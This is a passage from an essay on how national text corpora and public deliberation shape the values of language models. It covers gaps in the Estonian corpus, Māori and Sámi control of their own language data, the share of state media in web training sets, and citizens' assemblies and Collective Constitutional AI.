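About a quarter of the words in the books come from translations. A model trained on the books learns good Norwegian, but some of the ideas it learns are those of foreign authors. Even a neutral-looking rule can exclude people. For an earlier corpus, described in *Operationalizing a National Digital Library* (2021), Norway's National Library dropped texts that averaged fewer than six words per paragraph. This removed cartoons and picture books, which make up much of what small children read.

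The Estonian National Corpus has a gap from 1946 to 1989, almost the whole period of Soviet rule. *Estonian National Corpus 2023* (Kallas, Koppel and colleagues, 2025) lists literature from 1864 to 1945 and from 2000 to 2023, two general collections from 1990 to 2008, and web text gathered since 2013. A model trained on the corpus therefore learns about the missing decades mainly from people looking back on them, though there are good reasons to leave out books that censors approved.

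The corpus has also shifted towards the web. According to Sketch Engine's *The Estonian National Corpus 2021 (Estonian NC 2021)*, the older reference collection of 203 million words made up 44 per cent of the first national corpus in 2013, but only 8 per cent of the 2021 version. For *Addressing Historical and Contemporary Inequalities in Low-Resource Languages*, Antonijević Ubois (2026) interviewed ten specialists in Serbian language technology, who described web text as skewed towards entertainment, casual conversation and daily news. One had argued for including more women authors, but some colleagues gave priority to time and money.

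The values in a state's data also depend on which texts have survived and which ones libraries have scanned. German bombs destroyed more than 500,000 volumes in Serbia's National Library in 1941, and no corpus can include them. *Common Corpus* (2025), an open collection for training models, has 12.6 billion tokens of out-of-copyright New Zealand newspapers but only 0.5 billion of Danish books and newspapers. The New Zealand papers presumably include much of the colonial press, and few New Zealanders today would choose to pass on its views of Māori.

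A publisher can make these imbalances easier to correct. The Institute of the Estonian Language says it sorted its 2023 corpus into seven genres and 21 topics, so a willing developer could give blogs more weight and newspapers less.

### A government that speaks for the nation

A government might fill a corpus with its own views and present them as the country's. Supporters of publishing usually respond that anyone can inspect an open, documented corpus, whereas a covert campaign hides its origin. For example, most of the Chinese state text in the CulturaX dataset appeared on sites with no visible link to the government.

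In Estonia, too, ministers are somewhat removed from the corpus. Linguists at the University of Tartu began collecting it in 1998. The language institute now manages the work but does not own it, its director told ERR News. But the institute allocates the state's funding for the corpus, so the separation is incomplete.

Inspection also has limits. At 250 words a minute, a person would need about 29 years without sleep to read 3.8 billion words. Searching is quick, but it finds only what is in the corpus, not what the compilers left out. The catalogue entry gives the total size and names the parts but doesn't give the size of each. Publishing those sizes, along with a list of rejected sources and the reasons, would make the defence much stronger. The Institute of the Estonian Language is admirably frank about a smaller corpus of 10.4 million words, four fifths of it from newspapers, which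 it describes as a haphazard collection that isn't representative.

Openness mainly helps researchers, journalists and opposition parties. The mother who reads a chatbot's advice can't tell which texts influenced it.

### Peoples who want control of their own text

A corpus in the national language leaves out citizens who write in another. The National Library of Estonia includes smaller languages related to Estonian in its public corpus, but the corpus description doesn't mention Russian, which many residents speak at home. A state could add a minority's text, but some minorities object to others publishing it for them.

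Te Hiku Media, a broadcaster that belongs to five Māori tribes in the far north of New Zealand, has spent three decades recording native speakers. When it asked the public for more recordings to train speech software, it gathered over 300 hours in ten days, according to ITU. It then built its own transcription tool. In *He reo tuku iho, he reo ora* (2022), the broadcaster says it will not release Māori data openly. People who want access have to ask, and Te Hiku decides according to Māori custom.

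Te Hiku's licence treats the organisation as the guardian of the recordings, not their owner, and requires any benefit to flow back to the people they came from. Te Hiku argues that most Indigenous people lack the money and equipment to profit from open data, so releasing it would mainly help outsiders. In its words, to do so would be to "further allow ourselves to be colonised digitally". Some Estonians had a similar fear about Meta. *Estonian and big tech* (Vutt and Veisberga, 2025) reports critics' concern that global companies would gain more from the corpus than Estonia would.

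New Zealand's government can't easily decide on Māori people's behalf which values to publish. Taiuru (2025), a Māori specialist in data governance, points out that the government's AI strategy mentions neither the principles of Māori data sovereignty nor the Treaty of Waitangi, the 1840 agreement between Māori chiefs and the British Crown.

The strongest practical objection comes from researchers who share Te Hiku's aims. Wiechetek, Pirinen and colleagues develop language tools for the Sámi, the Indigenous people of northern Scandinavia, Finland and north-western Russia. In *The Ethical Question* (2024), they argue that companies which already ignored copyright are unlikely to respect a new licence, while small open-source projects will struggle to ask permission each time. This is less of a problem for recordings that Te Hiku keeps on its own platform, where it can control access. But withholding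 these recordings can't keep Māori out of foreign models, which will learn it from broadcasters' websites and old newspapers instead. Te Hiku also acknowledges that communities which lock knowledge away may keep it from their own members.

Sámi institutions have asked to be included, on conditions. The Sámi Parliament's *Innlegg ved panelsamtale under FNs ekspertmekanisme for urfolks rettigheter (EMRIP)*, a statement to a UN panel in July 2026, calls it crucial that Norway's national AI effort includes the Sámi, so that new language models reflect their reality. It also insists on free, prior and informed consent and real influence over how others collect and use Sámi data. The governing parties' programme, NSR's *Mánočalbmi-erklæringen* (2025), seeks AI that speaks Sámi languages well and portrays the culture correctly, and proposes working with the National Library. Sigma2's *Norwegian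 language models Borealis and the compute behind it* (2026) reports that the library's Borealis family now includes models for Sámi.

Some Sámi specialists want to reach foreign models too. In a discussion transcribed in Digital Watch's *Open Forum #73 Indigenous Peoples Languages in a Digital Age* (2025), Sjur Nørstebø Moshagen, who leads Sámi language technology at the University of Tromsø, asked how a community could add its language to models from OpenAI, Apple or Microsoft.

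Control matters for accuracy as well as for rights. South Sámi has about 500 speakers and a corpus of about two million tokens, written mostly by people who learned the language at school. About 9 per cent of the words contain spelling errors. Many writers also copy Norwegian or Swedish grammar. For example, the correct way to say "I have red trousers" is literally "mine are red trousers", but they write "I own red trousers". A model would learn the more frequent form as the normal one. Wiechetek and colleagues therefore want expert speakers to check both the texts and the models' output.

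### Honest official text and propaganda

A developer worried about state influence might filter state-run media out of its training data. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (Li, Haider and colleagues, 2026) makes it possible to estimate what would be lost. The researchers found 118 million articles from state and public media in FineWeb and FineWeb2, two open training collections. They also recorded whether the government controls each outlet, using a database that examines funding, ownership and editorial independence.

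| Language | Share of pages from state or public media | Of those, from controlled outlets |
|---|---|---|
| Uyghur | 17.8% | 58.5% |
| Belarusian | 7.8% | 59.9% |
| Norwegian Nynorsk | 7.7% | 0% |
| Serbian (Latin script) | 7.0% | 95.5% |
| Māori | 6.8% | 0% |
| Scottish Gaelic | 6.4% | 0% |

Such media supplied only 0.19 per cent of English pages in 2025, so the developer would hardly notice the loss if it filtered them out. In Nynorsk, the less common of Norway's two written standards, the same filter would remove one page in thirteen, all from independent outlets.

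Publishers' own choices are already having a similar effect. Among English pages from state and public media, the share from controlled outlets rose from 39 per cent in 2013 to 93 per cent in 2025. Li and colleagues attribute the recent jump mainly to independent outlets blocking crawlers. They applied 2025 labels to every year, and those labels had just moved the American government's foreign broadcasters into the controlled group, but with the 2022 labels the share still rises from 33 to 82 per cent. A public broadcaster that blocks crawlers to protect its journalism therefore increases the proportion of state propaganda in the pages they collect.

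Editorial independence is a sensible test for news, but a law gazette would fail it because the state controls every word. The developer also needs to ask whether the state has authority over the matter. Parliament decides that parents share 475 days of benefit, so its text is the best source for that rule. Parliament can't decide whether Estonia has the best family policy in Europe, so a ministry page that claims it does is advocacy. Advocacy can be legitimate if readers can see who wrote it and critics are free to answer. A model could learn the claim as the ministry's opinion. A scripted article published under someone else's name on a machine manufacturer's website fails all these tests.

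Some of these questions are easier to automate than others. A web address usually identifies a ministry, and a language model could separate rules from praise, with some mistakes. Finding disguised text is harder, because a passage that recurs across many sites may be propaganda or an ordinary vaccination schedule. A filter would have to check the passage's content as well as how often it appears.

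Mixing biased sources could be an alternative to removing them, but it doesn't necessarily make answers more accurate. Li and colleagues gave four older models news articles to consult while answering 720 questions about disputed territories. When the articles came from the media of all the countries claiming a territory, rather than from one country's media, the answers agreed more across languages but less with Wikipedia, which the researchers used as the standard of accuracy.

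### Asking people what a model should do

A corpus records what people happened to write, mostly before chatbots existed. A state that wants to know how citizens think a model should behave can ask them, and Switzerland, Taiwan and Anthropic have tried different ways of asking.

EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) describes a Swiss attempt. The organisers wrote to 7,000 random addresses in French-speaking Switzerland. Of the 734 people who answered a survey, 177 volunteered for four days of discussion in November 2025, and 40 took part. The volunteers were somewhat less right-wing than the other respondents, and the final draw only partly corrected this.

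The assembly produced 20 proposals. One was for a federal AI office that would respect human rights and Swiss values such as neutrality. Another was for lasting research funding, with Apertus named as an example. EPFL helped build Apertus, and an EPFL professor gave the opening talk, which covered open models and Swiss initiatives. Participants still rated EPFL's neutrality at 9.8 out of 11. The assembly addressed its proposals to politicians and society, and the final report records no change to any model.

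The survey gave developers clearer guidance, as ninety per cent of respondents thought AI systems should always tell users that they are dealing with a machine. Surveys are good for measuring support for a rule that someone has already written, as the Apertus team did with its charter, but they are less useful for finding rules that nobody thought to include. Only about a tenth of the people contacted answered this survey.

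In 2024, Taiwan's digital ministry sent text messages to 200,000 random numbers, then held an online assembly where about 450 people discussed what platforms should do about fraud and false information. Taiwan then passed a law that makes large platforms verify their advertisers. The assembly influenced regulation, but it wasn't designed to produce training material for a model.

Collective Constitutional AI was a 2023 experiment by Anthropic and the non-profit Collective Intelligence Project. About 1,000 Americans proposed rules for a chatbot and voted on one another's suggestions. Anthropic turned the widely supported ones into a written constitution and trained a small experimental model to follow it. This model showed less social bias than one trained on the company's own constitution and was about equally capable. Anthropic later chose one principle from the exercise, on respect for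 disability rights, to add to the constitution for Claude 3. Public deliberation therefore changed a released model, but only by one rule.

The experiment's way of counting votes would suit a divided country. Its software, Polis, sorts participants into groups that vote alike and, roughly speaking, multiplies the groups' rates of agreement. Suppose Estonians fall into one group with 80 per cent of the participants and another with 20 per cent:

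| | Large group agrees | Small group agrees | Overall | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule A | 90% | 20% | 76% | 0.18 |
| Rule B | 75% | 70% | 74% | 0.53 |

A simple majority vote slightly favours rule A, while the product strongly favours rule B, which both groups support. Using the product, a minority can stop the majority from presenting a contested view as everyone's, but it can't impose its own rule.

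A proposed rule for the mother's question might be that an assistant should ask about a parent's plans before recommending a date. Estonians who disagree about long leave could still agree on this rule. The state could write sample answers for developers that follow it, and publish them with the vote in each group.
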